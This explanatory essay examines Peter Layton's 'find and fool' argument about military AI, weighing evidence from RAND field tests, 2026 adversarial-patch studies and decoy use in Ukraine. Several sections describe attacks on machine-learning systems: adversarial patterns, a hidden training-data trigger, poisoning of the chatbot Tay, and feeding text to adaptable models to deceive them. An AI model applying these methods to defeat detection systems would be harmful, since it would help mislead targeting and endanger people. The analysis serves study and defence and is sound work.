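# Peter Layton on deception and the fragility of military AI

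## What is Layton's argument, and what does "find and fool" mean?

Peter Layton is an Australian defence analyst who studies how armed forces might fight with artificial intelligence (AI). His main claim is that, at least for some years, AI will be useful in war chiefly for finding forces that the enemy has hidden and for fooling the enemy's AI, which is trying to do the same. He calls this "find and fool". Layton expects a battlefield crowded with false targets, where neither side can be sure what is real. This would be slower and more confusing than the kind of war discussed in much of the public debate about military AI, which concerns robots that kill on their own authority or wars too fast for people to follow.

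Layton came to the subject from force planning, which means deciding what units and equipment an armed force should have. He did this work for a time at the Pentagon. When he wrote his two main papers on AI, he was a group captain in the Royal Australian Air Force Reserve, equivalent to an army colonel. He is a visiting fellow at the Griffith Asia Institute, part of Griffith University, and an associate fellow of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London.

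Layton (2018), in *Algorithmic Warfare*, surveyed for the air force what machine learning could and could not do in war. Layton (2021), in *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles*, a paper for the Australian Defence College, set out "find and fool" and applied it to fighting at sea, on land and in the air. *The Artificial Intelligence Battlespace*, his commentary for the think tank RUSI, is a short version of that paper. He returned to the idea in light of the wars in Gaza and Ukraine in *Artificial intelligence at war* (2024), written for The Strategist, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's commentary site.

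Layton's latest work is mostly about how to equip air forces for long wars. In *Heterogenous Air Power at War*, a conference talk, Layton (2026) argued that air forces built around a few expensive crewed aircraft would not last through a long war, and should mix them with rockets, missiles and drones. His article in the Royal Australian Air Force's *Building Fighting Depth* (2026) makes the same case. He mentioned AI only in passing in the talk, but included deception in his closing list of things that will endure. He said decoy drones had figured prominently in all six air wars he had reviewed from mid-2025.

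### The argument in outline

Put as a chain of steps, the argument runs like this:

1. AI is a commercial technology, so each side should expect the other to have AI as good as its own, or better.
2. AI picks objects out of a cluttered background better than people do, and much faster.
3. Whatever an enemy can find, it can soon hit with precise long-range weapons.
4. An opponent can fool the AI that does the finding.
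5. Each side will therefore try to mislead the other's search while it carries on its own.
6. Since the AI will make mistakes, and the enemy will be working to cause them, people must work alongside it and keep checking it.

Layton argues that AI will spread to both sides because many algorithms are public and anyone can rent computing power. He adds that Islamic State flew armed hobby drones in Iraq, which is weaker evidence, since a hobby drone with a grenade needs no AI. He admits that chips are an exception. When he wrote, nearly 80 per cent of the world's chip foundries and assembly and test plants were in Northeast Asia, and the United States was using export controls to keep China from making the most advanced chips. "As good or better" is probably best taken as a rule for planners, since a force loses little by preparing for a cleverer enemy than the one it meets.

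Machine learning is the reason AI is good at finding things and also the reason it can be fooled. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov using rules that programmers had written with the help of grandmasters. In machine learning, people instead supply examples, called training data, and the software derives the rules from them. Given enough photographs labelled "transport aircraft", it learns which features to look for. It can then search hours of drone video for those features and attach a degree of confidence to each match. Layton's 2018 paper shows why this is attractive with the case of a US Air Force sensor for watching whole cities, which collected so much that 20 analysts working around the clock could exploit barely a tenth of it.

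Layton points out in both papers that the software has learned facts about its examples, not about the world. An opponent who can guess what the examples looked like can show the software something it will misread.

Both papers also assume narrow AI, meaning AI that matches or beats people at particular tasks in one domain. AlphaGo, the Google program that defeated the world's best Go player, could play only on the standard 19-by-19 board. Its makers would have had to retrain it and change its code for any other size. Layton thought general AI, which would match people at any task, was several decades away. He wrote that nearly two years before ChatGPT came out, and later progress has cast more doubt on this assumption than on any of his others.

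The link between detection and destruction is older than military AI. Layton quotes a 2016 US Marine Corps document: "to be detected is to be targeted is to be killed". His example is a Ukrainian brigade near Zelenopillya in July 2014. Small Russian drones appeared over the column, rockets soon followed, and within five minutes two understrength battalions had lost their equipment and about 30 soldiers were dead. AI lets forces search more widely and strike sooner. Layton thinks it also speeds up command, because commanders who know sooner where the enemy is can decide sooner what to do.

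Layton uses "fool" for both a weakness of AI (others can fool it) and a use of AI (it can help its owner fool others). These claims are separate, since a machine that is easy to fool need not be good at fooling others, and an inflatable tank might fool an image classifier without using any AI. In Layton's scheme, AI mostly adds movement to deception. Uncrewed vehicles that steer themselves can carry jammers and false-signal transmitters around the battlefield, which makes them harder for the enemy to hit than a fixed jammer. They are also cheap enough to lose, so they can operate close to the enemy.

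Layton divides fooling into deception and confusion. Deception means reinforcing what an enemy commander expects and then doing something different. He considers its effect uncertain, because nobody can know what the commander is thinking, but he thinks it is worth trying because it risks little. Confusion is a more modest aim, in which the enemy still detects that something is there but cannot tell what it is.

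### One detection, from sensor to strike

Layton's land warfare concept shows most clearly how finding would work and where it could go wrong. Suppose an enemy supply truck crosses a valley at night.

Well before the war, the defender spread a field of cheap, networked sensors across the valley. Some pick up vibration or sound, others images or radio emissions. They have been there long enough for the software to learn what an ordinary night looks like, so the truck stands out. False information can enter at this first stage. The sensors can accurately detect something fake, such as a decoy truck or a transmitter that copies a truck's signals. Layton also warned in 2018 that small sensors often lack the computing power to run good security software, which could let an intruder insert readings of objects that don't exist.

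Each sensor does some of the analysis on the spot and sends the result to the cloud, the remote computers that the whole force shares. The enemy can jam the signal or break into the network at this stage. Layton concedes that reliance on AI exposes a force to cyber attack, and he expects weapons systems to remain vulnerable to it.

The reports then reach a fusion facility, where software combines the vibration, sound and image into a single track and predicts where the truck is going. This data fusion makes fooling harder, because a decoy must now sound and radiate like the real thing as well as look like it. Layton thinks the deceiver may have to maintain the deception until the war ends. But deception gets easier again if the enemy destroys or disrupts the facility, or blinds part of the sensor field.

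Another layer of software keeps track of which guns, missiles and drones are available. It gives the commander a list of targets in order of priority, with a suggested weapon and time for each. Once the commander approves, the software assigns the weapon, passes on the coordinates, checks that no friendly forces are in the way and, if needed, orders more ammunition. The sensor field then reports whether the strike worked.

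The commander's approval is a weaker safeguard than it may appear, because the commander is judging the software's picture, and a fake that has got past the fusion stage will look like every other entry on the list. The damage report has a similar defect because it comes from the same sensors that reported the truck. If they mistook a decoy for a truck, they may later report a destroyed truck.

Parts of this chain already existed when Layton wrote. In a US Army live-fire demonstration in Germany, a program called Prometheus picked targets out of satellite data and another, called SHOT, matched them to available weapons. This took a few seconds instead of minutes or hours, but that result doesn't measure how accurate the programs would be against an enemy using decoys.

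### Why data, more than links

Since the late 1990s, military planners have tended to picture a modern force as a network of sensors, commanders and weapons, and to treat the communication links as the most important part. Layton argues that AI shifts the emphasis from the links to the data. Software that learns is only as good as the examples it learns from. If both sides can use public algorithms and rent computing power, data is the main advantage one can have over the other. Robots that process their own sensor readings also need less bandwidth, so they depend less on the links.

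Prediction is a further reason. Western officers learn to think of combat decisions as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, a scheme devised by the American strategist John Boyd. The loop starts from something that has already happened. Layton proposes "sense–predict–agree–act" instead. The software senses the surroundings, forecasts what the enemy might do and suggests a response, a person agrees, and the software sends instructions to the robots. These forecasts depend on models of both forces, and much of the data for the models must be collected before the fighting starts.

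If Layton is right about this, the best way to attack a network also changes, from cutting its links to corrupting its data, because a force notices a dead link but may not notice wrong data.

He probably overstates the case, though. His own chain cannot run without links, since he gives the cloud a central role in it. In his chapter on naval war, he expects jamming to make contact with uncrewed ships near the enemy unreliable. He also concedes that collected data may matter less as software learns to generate its own training examples. It would be safer to say that the links are as necessary as ever and that the data now needs defending too.

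### From the 2018 paper to the 2021 paper

Layton's 2018 work already contained much of the material for "fool". He wrote that smart machines have limits that others can exploit, and gave the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that kept learning from its conversations on Twitter. Users fed it abuse, it began to reply with racist slang, and Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours. Layton noted that malicious people could plant a bias in training data. He also observed that machines do best where there is little uncertainty, and that adversaries in war try to create as much uncertainty as they can.

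In 2018 these were mostly warnings to the machine's owner. The 2021 paper turns them into tactics to use against an enemy, with specific vehicles in specific places.

His view of speed changed as well. In his summary of the 2018 paper for the *Over the Horizon* journal, Layton described a "machine-speed hyperwar" and concluded that machines "seem set to remake our ways of war". Three years later he expected AI to "enable the battlespace, not remake it", at least in the short to medium term. His reason, given in the RUSI commentary, is that hyperwar presumes near-perfect targeting, which AI used for deception may prevent. With thousands of plausible targets and only a few real ones, he expects a "balance of confusion", with long lulls while each side works out what is happening, broken by short exchanges of fire.

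Layton's 2024 article for The Strategist does not entirely fit this picture. In it, he imagines a war between China and a US-led coalition over the first island chain, which runs from Indonesia through Taiwan to Japan. Each side readily finds and targets whatever is on its own side of the chain, and the islands become a no man's land that neither can cross without prohibitive losses. Both accounts end in something like stalemate, but finding works badly in the earlier one and very well in this one. The phrase "find and fool" does not specify whether finding or fooling will prevail.

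### What kind of work this is

*Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles* is a concept paper. Layton offers its ideas for debate and acknowledges that thinking about future war is necessarily speculative. To keep the paper from becoming fiction, he starts from Russian, Chinese and American military thinking and from equipment that existed or was in development around 2020. Much of his information about the equipment comes from the trade press and manufacturers' brochures, which can reasonably show that a device exists but are rather poor evidence of how well it would work in a war.

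Layton had not wargamed the concepts, and he names wargames, modelling or simulation as the next step. The paper covers sea, land and air separately, gives logistics limited attention, and discusses cyber and space only where they affect fighting in the other three domains. The thin treatment of cyber is awkward for an argument that relies so heavily on data, since breaking into a network is one of the most obvious ways to corrupt its data.

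A bigger gap is that Layton designs the forces of only one side, although find and fool is a claim about what two sides do to each other. He acknowledges this and calls for force-on-force study, because an opponent will probably use AI in ways his paper does not cover and fight by different concepts.

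## Why does Layton expect machine learning to fail in battle, and does that still hold?

Layton expects some failures to happen by accident, when the software meets something its training examples did not prepare it for, and others because an opponent deliberately causes them. His 2021 paper discusses the two together, but progress in AI since then is much more relevant to accidental failure than to deliberate deception.

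### Failures without an enemy

Layton writes that the most common cause of failure is training data that does not represent the conditions in which the system is used, often because the data is too clean. For example, developers might train a system on sharp photographs of whole vehicles, but cameras in the field might produce blurred images of vehicles half hidden by trees. The features the software learned to rely on are then missing or distorted, so its answer is wrong or uncertain.

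Layton points to US Army trials of robotic combat vehicles, whose software recognised threats well while the vehicle stood still and poorly once it moved. According to his source, Breaking Defense's *Robots & Puddles* (2020), the weapon and its sights bounced too much for the software to get a clear picture. A human gunner looking through the same sights would presumably have struggled too, so this is rather weak evidence that machine learning in particular is fragile. The puddles are a better example. The robots could steer around rocks and tree stumps, but they could not distinguish a puddle two inches deep from one deep enough to submerge the vehicle. The sensors could not measure the depth, and the software could not infer it from context, as a soldier would.

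Information may also be missing because someone has hidden it or because nobody has it. AlphaGo Zero, a later version of Google's Go program, needed only the rules and three days of play against itself to beat its predecessor. But Go players can see every stone on the board, while a commander cannot see the enemy's reserves. Layton adds that a simulation can run millions of games in days, while real-world experience can't be sped up and mistakes there can be severe.

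Layton calls AI "brittle", meaning that it can fail when conditions differ even slightly from those of its training. In 2018 he explained that this is hard to manage because a system closely tuned to its data gives little sign of where its competence ends, so it may fail suddenly instead of getting gradually worse. A machine learning to land an aircraft may need separate data for each type of condition it will face.

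A road accident shows what such a failure can look like, even when nobody is trying to fool the system. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND, describes how an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The woman was wheeling a bicycle across the road at night, away from any crossing. The car had a camera, radar and a laser scanner, but its software reclassified her at least six times in under six seconds. Each time, it discarded its record of her movements, so it never had enough history to predict that she would cross the car's path.

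Even a system that starts well loses accuracy over time because the world changes while the software's rules stay fixed after training. Engineers call this concept drift. An army that repaints its vehicles, buys new ones or changes how it moves will look less and less like the examples the system was trained on. The remedy is to retrain on fresh data, but Layton argues that this may be difficult in war. Forces often fight in places where they have collected little data. The data they do collect can lose its value as soon as the tactical situation changes, and they may have no time to label, clean and train on it. If he is right, a system is weakest in the first days of a campaign in unfamiliar country.

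The last of these weaknesses is low explainability. Deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, calculates in many layers and spreads the rules it derives over a vast number of numerical settings that nobody can read as reasons. Layton's 2018 paper points out that people who don't know how a machine reached its decision don't know which data would train it better. This is partly why he wants people to keep checking the output.

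### Does a system in use keep learning?

Layton's 2021 paper describes deep-learning systems as continually training themselves on the data they receive in operation, but most do not. Training sets a network's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Developers usually fix the weights before they release the system, which then uses the same weights for every image it processes. To add anything new, the developers train an updated version separately and release that.

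Layton presents the chatbot Tay's descent into racist replies as a speeded-up case of concept drift, in which a model goes out of date. He adds that Alice, a chatbot from the Russian company Yandex, went wrong within a day of going online. But Tay's users corrupted the data it was learning from, which is data poisoning. They could do so directly because Tay retrained on what people said to it. An enemy who drives a strangely painted truck past a recogniser with fixed weights may fool it every time, but the encounter won't change those weights.

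An enemy can still use this route when the weights are fixed, because an army that gathers battlefield images to train the system's next version will gather some that the enemy arranged for it to see. Very little bad data may be needed. Communications of the ACM, a computing society's magazine, gives an example from the computer scientist Hava Siegelmann in which near-invisible images of Wonder Woman in distinctive glasses, slipped into the training data, can lead a system to identify anyone in such glasses as Wonder Woman. Testers would find this flaw hard to detect, since the system behaves normally until the glasses appear.

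Layton recognises that a force faces a risk whether or not it lets the system retrain. A system left alone behaves predictably but goes out of date, while one that retrains on whatever data it encounters can become erratic much sooner. People can vet the new data before the system trains on it, but that takes time, and Layton expects time to be short.

### How much effort does fooling take?

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a system err, without any change to the system itself. Training calculates how to adjust an algorithm's weights to reduce its errors, and an attacker can use much the same calculation to find changes to the input that increase them. The altered input may look harmless to a person. In 2018, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made a toy turtle with a surface pattern that led Google's image software to label it a rifle from several angles.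 Siegelmann gives a military example, in which a vision system classifies a tank covered in tiny pictures of cows as a herd of cows.

The attacker does not need a copy of the enemy's software. According to Communications of the ACM, different networks often learn the same patterns from similar data, so an input that fools one will frequently fool another.

Layton claims that fooling an algorithm takes considerably less effort than developing one. His only support is the example of methods individuals can use to defeat face recognition, and he gives no measurements. The claim is plausible in a laboratory, where the attacker controls the input exactly. In war, the attacker also has to get an altered object in front of the right sensor, make sure it works in changing light and from different angles, and find out whether it fooled the algorithm.

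In the RAND study of these practical difficulties, Zhang and colleagues imagined a US force searching for one valuable enemy asset with aerial cameras, imaging radar and intercepted communications. The enemy tries to hide the asset from the AI that sorts this material, and can change physical objects or its own transmissions but cannot break into American networks.

The first test, run on a computer, produced results that favour Layton. A small image classifier normally labelled 73 per cent of pictures correctly. An attacker with a perfect copy of it cut that to 8 per cent, and an attacker who knew neither its design nor its training data still cut it to 18 per cent. But the pictures were tiny and the attacker could alter every pixel, and nobody has that much control over a scene in front of an enemy's camera.

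The team then fixed printed patterns to a Jeep in the desert and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet. They had designed the patterns with full knowledge of the three detection models they were meant to fool. When they added such patterns to images digitally, detection fell almost to zero. The printed patterns sometimes caused errors too, such as making one Jeep register as two objects, but they stopped working above roughly 100 feet because the camera could no longer make them out. Real surveillance aircraft fly far higher, and the team estimated that an enemy would need patterns at least the size of football fields, which are too large for a moving vehicle.

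They also calculated that a pattern that worked in 99 video frames out of 100 would still let the AI identify the vehicle every 3.3 seconds, often enough to track it. The real gaps between detections are probably longer, and could be much longer, because the calculation assumes that errors in successive frames are unrelated, as they acknowledge in a note. Successive frames of the same vehicle look much alike, so a pattern that works in one is likely to work in the next.

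The radar and voice tests are the most interesting for Layton's claim, because they compared clever methods with crude ones or looked at how easily the defender could recover. In a simulation, small metal reflectors on vehicles cut a radar model's accuracy score from 57 to 32. Retraining brought it back to 56, and reflectors show up so brightly that they tell the searcher where to look. For voices, the team used software that normally identified the speaker in 82 per cent of recordings:

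| What the team did to the recording | Speakers identified correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 82% |
| Lowered the volume | 75% |
| Applied a sophisticated adversarial attack | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Reduced the sampling rate | 32% |

The comparison slightly disadvantages the sophisticated attack because its inventors designed it for use against transcription software. Even so, two of the crude methods did far more damage with much less work.

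Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial attacks meant to hide objects are a smaller danger to the US military than academic research suggests. This counts against one way of fooling AI, the specially computed pattern. It does not refute Layton's broader claim about effort, since the researchers also say that simpler methods are often cheaper and work better. Much of his concept also depends on decoys, which make the AI detect something that isn't there, and the team did not test them.

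Once defenders discover an attack, they can usually retrain the software against it, so the attacker may be able to use it only once. But a successful attempt to hide something triggers no alarm, and according to the study, how long discovery takes depends partly on luck.

Research from 2026 has not settled how well printed patterns fool detectors outdoors. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, put a poster-sized pattern on a car roof and reduced an aerial detector's confidence to between about a fifth and a third of its usual level. They knew everything about the detector, YOLOv3, which was already several years old. Strips laid on the ground around the car were the most effective arrangement on the computer, but not outdoors.

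Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) found the opposite in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*. They designed their patterns around the colours a particular printer could produce and the detail a camera could pick up from the air. They compared each pattern with a control of the same size and found that most of the apparent success against object detectors came from sticking anything at all on the vehicle. In simulation, the pattern never added more than 2.6 percentage points against any of the four detectors. They found no effect when they printed and photographed the decals, but this physical test was too small to be conclusive. It could rule out only a success rate above about 13 per cent, and the simulation had predicted 12.

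These attacks disappoint because their patterns also come from machine learning and share the weakness Layton found in the systems they are supposed to beat. Designers develop them in clean conditions that don't match the battlefield. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) notes that camouflage designed in simulation may not work on real vehicles. It also notes that object detectors generally withstand tiny changes to pixels better than the image classifiers in the famous early demonstrations.

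Armed forces are preparing for such attacks anyway. *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) reports that China's army is training troops to disguise vehicles from AI and to feed it poisoned data. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ran a programme called Guaranteed AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) to develop defences. One approach was to use several kinds of sensor and check that their readings agree with each other and with what people know about the world.

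The two people who led GARD disagreed about how bad the problem is. Siegelmann, who started the program, told Communications of the ACM that the vulnerability is intrinsic to deep learning. Her successor, Bruce Draper, had seen nothing in actual use that seriously worried him, and hoped to make systems very difficult, though not impossible, to fool. Even that would be hard to verify. An encryption scheme comes with an estimate of how long it can resist attack, but the security researcher Battista Biggio told the magazine that AI was very far from having anything similar.

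### Which premises have aged?

In 2021 Layton wrote that machine-learning systems had minimal ability to reason and could not transfer what they learned in one domain to another. The claim about transfer was too strong even then. In a 2018 paper he had acknowledged that new techniques could help a system move between similar tasks, and gave the example of Google's Go-playing software learning chess in four hours.

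The general-purpose models of 2026 have made both statements out of date. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive puzzles without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the aim by trial and error. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle and the leading models scored under 1 per cent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 per cent on the standard version, and 100 per cent with software adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that month. Whether or not these models count as general AI, planners can no longer safely assume, as Layton did, that general AI is several decades away.

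This weakens some of the causes of failure Layton identifies more than others. Unfamiliar theatres and sparse data should matter less to a model that already has broad knowledge and can work from a written description or a few pictures. Concept drift remains a problem because training still stops on some date, but operators can now give a model newer information without retraining it.

Low explainability is the weakness that has changed least. Models can give reasons for their answers, but a plausible reason may not be the real one. Siegelmann warned in Communications of the ACM that AI that explains itself is the easiest kind to trick, "because we teach the network to say what will convince us". Layton reported a similar worry in 2018.

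Hardware also limits where the new models can be used in Layton's concept. Its cheap sensors and small drones process their own data on very low-power chips, and the models with high ARC-AGI-3 scores need far more computing power than that. These models could help at a headquarters, where the reports come together, well before they could run on the sensors themselves. The software on the sensors may stay narrow and brittle for some time.

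None of this shows whether the new models are hard to deceive. The puzzles in ARC-AGI-3 are unfamiliar, but nobody changes them during play to mislead the player. An officer may master an unfamiliar job in a week and still believe a forged report. Adaptability may even give an enemy another way to deceive a model, because a model that can pick up a task from a few lines of text responds to whatever text reaches it, and the enemy may be able to supply some of that text.

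There is little direct evidence. CLIPSeg, one of the systems that Shrestha and colleagues tested, combines vision and language to mark out in an image whatever object the user names. In simulation, a pattern limited to an evenly spaced set of digital colours was consistently more effective against it than one limited to the colours measured from a real printer. The choice of pattern therefore mattered even against a system that can search for anything its user can name. But CLIPSeg is much simpler than the models of late 2026, so the result doesn't show how those would perform.

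Finding out would require a test against an opponent. DARPA's newer programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is meant to build a team of specialists to provide that test. They would attack the AI in military drones and ground vehicles under realistic conditions, using physical, electronic and cyber methods as an enemy would.

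## How would armed forces deceive each other's AI, and does it work in war?

Layton distinguishes deception, which has to plant a particular false belief, from confusion, which needs only enough clutter to hide what is real. Ryan and Singer (2025) describe much the same split in older military terms in *The Future of Deception in War*, a study for the think tank New America that draws on visits to Ukraine. "M-type" deception makes the victim surer of a wrong answer, while "A-type" makes the victim less sure of any answer. They repeat a maxim from a 1981 CIA project that planners should prefer M-type where they can. A commander who is certain of a falsehood will commit forces to it, while one who is confused may wait and keep looking.

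Most of what Layton proposes is confusion, including some of what he calls deception.

### At sea, on land and in the air

Layton thinks AI will make ships so easy to find that captains should assume the enemy knows where they are. In the short version of his naval chapter, he cites as evidence equipment such as the Ocean of Things, a DARPA project to scatter thousands of small floats that detect passing ships. The floats cost about $500 each in batches of 50,000. AI would combine their data with data from satellites, drones and sonar to build a "digital ocean", a constantly updated model of everything afloat in a limited area such as the South China Sea.

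Layton proposes sending several uncrewed boats out of port with a warship, each broadcasting a noisy copy of the warship's electronic signals or sound. The digital ocean then shows several identical warships. Layton classifies this as deception, but the effect he describes is uncertainty about which ship is real. To deceive by his own definition, the boats would have to persuade the enemy of something specific, such as that the fleet had gone north when it had gone south.

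The trick would also be hard to start in port. Layton quotes William Williamson of the US Naval Postgraduate School, who predicts that an enemy will be able to watch ships in harbour and know when they leave to within hours or even minutes. A camera that can show this can also show whether a vessel is a warship or a small boat, so the trick would work only after the enemy had lost sight of the group. Layton's second naval idea avoids this problem by using floats, gliders and uncrewed vessels to fill the operating area with false contacts, so that the enemy can't tell which contacts are warships.

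Deceiving AI is harder on land. Every unit has many signatures, which are the heat, sound, vibration, radar reflections and radio signals that give it away. Data fusion combines readings of these signatures, so camouflage, decoys and jamming have to be consistent across all of them. In *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles in the Land Domain*, a commentary on the concept published by Grounded Curiosity, an Australian Army officer accepts that nobody can hide every signature all the time and concludes that soldiers must learn to control which ones the enemy detects.

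Layton would therefore combine deception with strikes on the enemy's sensors and the facility that combines their data. His own side's AI can help locate these targets. A dummy tank that looks right but doesn't shake the ground is much more convincing once the vibration sensors are gone.

In the air, the deception may need to last only as long as a raid. In *AI-Enabled War-in-the-Air*, Layton suggests using drones that electronically imitate fighters on patrol and ground robots that drive around imitating mobile missile batteries. The real aircraft would keep moving between a permanent base and several temporary airfields around it. Ideally, the enemy would attack an empty airfield and waste missiles it could not replace in a short war.

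Air forces have long disliked this sort of dispersal because each extra airfield needs its own stores and staff. Layton thinks automation removes this objection, because robots could refuel and arm the aircraft and uncrewed trucks could bring supplies. But if the trucks go only to the airfields in use, the enemy can identify those airfields by tracking the trucks, so the defender would have to send convoys to empty airfields as well.

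### What a decoy is worth

The effect of decoys depends heavily on their quality, as a hypothetical example (not Layton's) shows. Suppose one warship sails with four decoys, and the enemy's AI flags the real ship as a warship 90 per cent of the time. If it also flags each decoy 60 per cent of the time, it will flag on average 0.9 real ships and 2.4 decoys, so only about 27 per cent of the flagged contacts (0.9 out of 3.3) are real. If the decoys are poor and the AI flags each one only 10 per cent of the time, the share rises to about 69 per cent (0.9 out of 1.3).

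An enemy who fired at everything flagged would attack 3.7 contacts for each real ship if there were four good decoys, and 1.4 if there were four poor ones. More decoys can make up for poor quality, but it would take 24 poor ones to create as many false targets as four good ones.

The next case adds a second sensor of a different type, and a contact counts as a warship only if both sensors flag it. The table assumes the two sensors make mistakes independently.

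| Case | Real ships flagged | Decoys flagged | Share of flagged contacts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor, good decoys | 0.90 | 2.40 | 27% |
| One sensor, poor decoys | 0.90 | 0.40 | 69% |
| Two sensors, decoys good against both | 0.81 | 1.44 | 36% |
| Two sensors, decoys good against only one | 0.81 | 0.24 | 77% |

The second sensor helps a lot against a decoy that copies only one signature, such as a boat that broadcasts the right radar signals but still sounds like a boat. It helps much less against a decoy that copies both. It also makes the searcher miss the real ship 19 per cent of the time instead of 10. If whatever fools one sensor tends to fool the other, the gain shrinks and, in the worst case, disappears.

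### Ukraine: fooling people

Layton's 2024 article for The Strategist presents the war in Ukraine as one of finding and fooling. He wrote that digital technology had made the battlefield "almost transparent", creating a deadly zone extending about 40 kilometres on either side of the front line, which neither army could break through to win.

The article appeared in August 2024, the month Ukrainian troops surprised Russia by crossing into its Kursk region. Ukraine had gathered the assault force in the neighbouring Sumy region, ostensibly to defend it, and had encouraged the belief that it could no longer attack on a large scale. Ryan and Singer use the operation to argue that "transparency" is an overstatement, since nobody could achieve surprise on a truly transparent battlefield. Kursk was deception in Layton's strict sense, because Ukraine disguised the purpose of troops that sensors could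 count. The deception did not require AI on either side.

The best-documented decoys are Ukraine's fake Patriots, copies of the American air defence system that protects its cities from ballistic missiles. According to the Modern War Institute's *False Targets, Real Survivability*, by two US Army officers, Ukrainian units build them from painted wood, metal and parts from broken equipment. A team stays nearby to move the fake radar and launchers, and tends to them after an attack so that the Russians think they hit something valuable.

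Russian officials claimed to have destroyed at least five Patriot systems by May 2025 and as many as five more later that year. Ukraine had received only seven batteries by October and was still using Patriots. The officers take the gap as proof that the decoys work. It is some evidence, but Russia has reasons to exaggerate its successes even if no decoy fooled anyone, so the gap doesn't show how many missiles or drones Russia used on decoys.

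These decoys mainly deceive people. Russian analysts look at low-resolution video, because jamming limits what the drones can send back and Ukrainian air defences keep the better surveillance drones away. In the officers' example, the decoy had already drawn a strike when Russian military bloggers studied the footage and noticed wooden interceptors, the wrong generator and a crew member calmly driving a tow truck up to the "destroyed" radar.

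Other tricks targeted human ears and eyes. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, recalls that his first task in a command post at Pokrovsk, in January 2025, was to make a fake radio call for Russian eavesdroppers. Before an attack near Lyptsi in December 2024, Ukrainian drones dropped loudspeakers behind Russian lines to play recordings of soldiers' voices. Ground robots and drones then took a section of trench without any Ukrainian soldier crossing the front line. The use of loudspeakers is close to Layton's idea of uncrewed vehicles carrying false signals towards the enemy, but Ryan and Singer's account doesn't separate the effect of the voices from the shock of being attacked by robots.

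Layton's air proposals also have a partial counterpart in Ukraine. Trench Art's *There Are A Bunch Of Fake F-16s Sitting Around In Ukraine* (2026) reported that in January 2026 a Russian drone flew to an air base about 200 kilometres behind the front and blew up a fake F-16 fighter. Russia's decoys also include dummy launchers, which its troops leave in plain view near much better hidden real ones, according to Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance*. Ukrainian drone operators who know this habit can take a conspicuous launcher as a reason to search the surrounding trees.

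Russia's air raids are the clearest case of large-scale confusion. Russia launched about 2,300 drones in November 2024, and British officials quoted by The Washington Times (2024) estimated that up to 60 per cent may have been decoys, smaller and cheaper than the Shahed attack drones they accompanied. The officials thought the decoys were meant to clutter Ukrainian radar and wear out air defence teams. More recently, Russia has fitted some Shaheds with dummy air-to-air missiles. In Kyiv Post's *Russia Fits Fake Missiles on Shahed Drones to Mislead Ukrainian Defenses*, the Ukrainian specialist Beskrestnov expects every interceptor unit to chase such an "important" target.

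It is hard to tell from the figures how much the decoys help. The Institute for Science and International Security's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* counted 886 hits from 5,131 launches that month, or 17 per cent, the third-highest monthly rate of the year. But that rate also depends on routes, weather and the supply of interceptors, and there is no similar month without decoys to compare it with.

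Martelli (2026), in *Aerei e carri armati gonfiabili comprati dalla Cina*, relays a Telegraph report that Russia is buying inflatable aircraft, tanks and missile systems from China. An inflatable aircraft costs a few hundred dollars, and Ukraine reportedly spends thousands hitting false targets. Decoys favour the deceiver only while they cost less than the weapons used to hit them. Layton's case for decoys is probably stronger at sea and in the air than in the trenches, because an army with enough cheap drones can hit every doubtful target along a front, while a navy with a few dozen long-range missiles has to be selective.

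Evidence from later wars is weaker. Layton noticed decoy drones in all six recent air wars, but their presence shows only that armed forces think they are worth buying.

### Ukraine: fooling machines

Decoys fooled machines well before machine learning was used in battle. The Phalanx, a warship's last defence against missiles, is an automatic gun that follows rules written by programmers. Layton notes that the one time it fired in combat with people only supervising, it shot at a cloud of chaff (metallic strips that ships release to confuse radar) instead of the missile.

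In the best-known attempt to fool newer software, Russia laid car tyres over its bombers in 2023. Some missiles compare what their camera shows with stored images of the target, and the tyres spoil the match. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* reports that Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, confirmed this purpose, saying that with tyres on the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". Russia's Black Sea Fleet apparently tried something similar. The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* describes warships with large areas painted black, probably to break up their outline for the Storm Shadow missile, though it presents this only as a theory.

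By 2026 Ukraine was using drones that recognise targets themselves, and Russian troops were adapting. Chapple's *Zebra Trucks* describes military vehicles painted in bold stripes, like the "dazzle" patterns of First World War ships. In November, *Russia 'uses dummy soldiers' to fool Ukrainian drones* (Miller, 2026) reported mannequins in trenches, which an AI-guided drone might waste its ammunition on.

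These methods are cruder than the computed patterns that did poorly in outdoor tests, and may work better for that reason. A tyre is large enough for a camera to pick up from a distance, and a mannequin doesn't depend on any detail of the enemy's software. But the evidence so far is about what the Russians intended, and Moore's explanation of the tyres doesn't show that they saved a bomber. To know whether stripes or mannequins work, someone would have to compare how often drones miss with and without them, and separate the drone's errors from its operator's.

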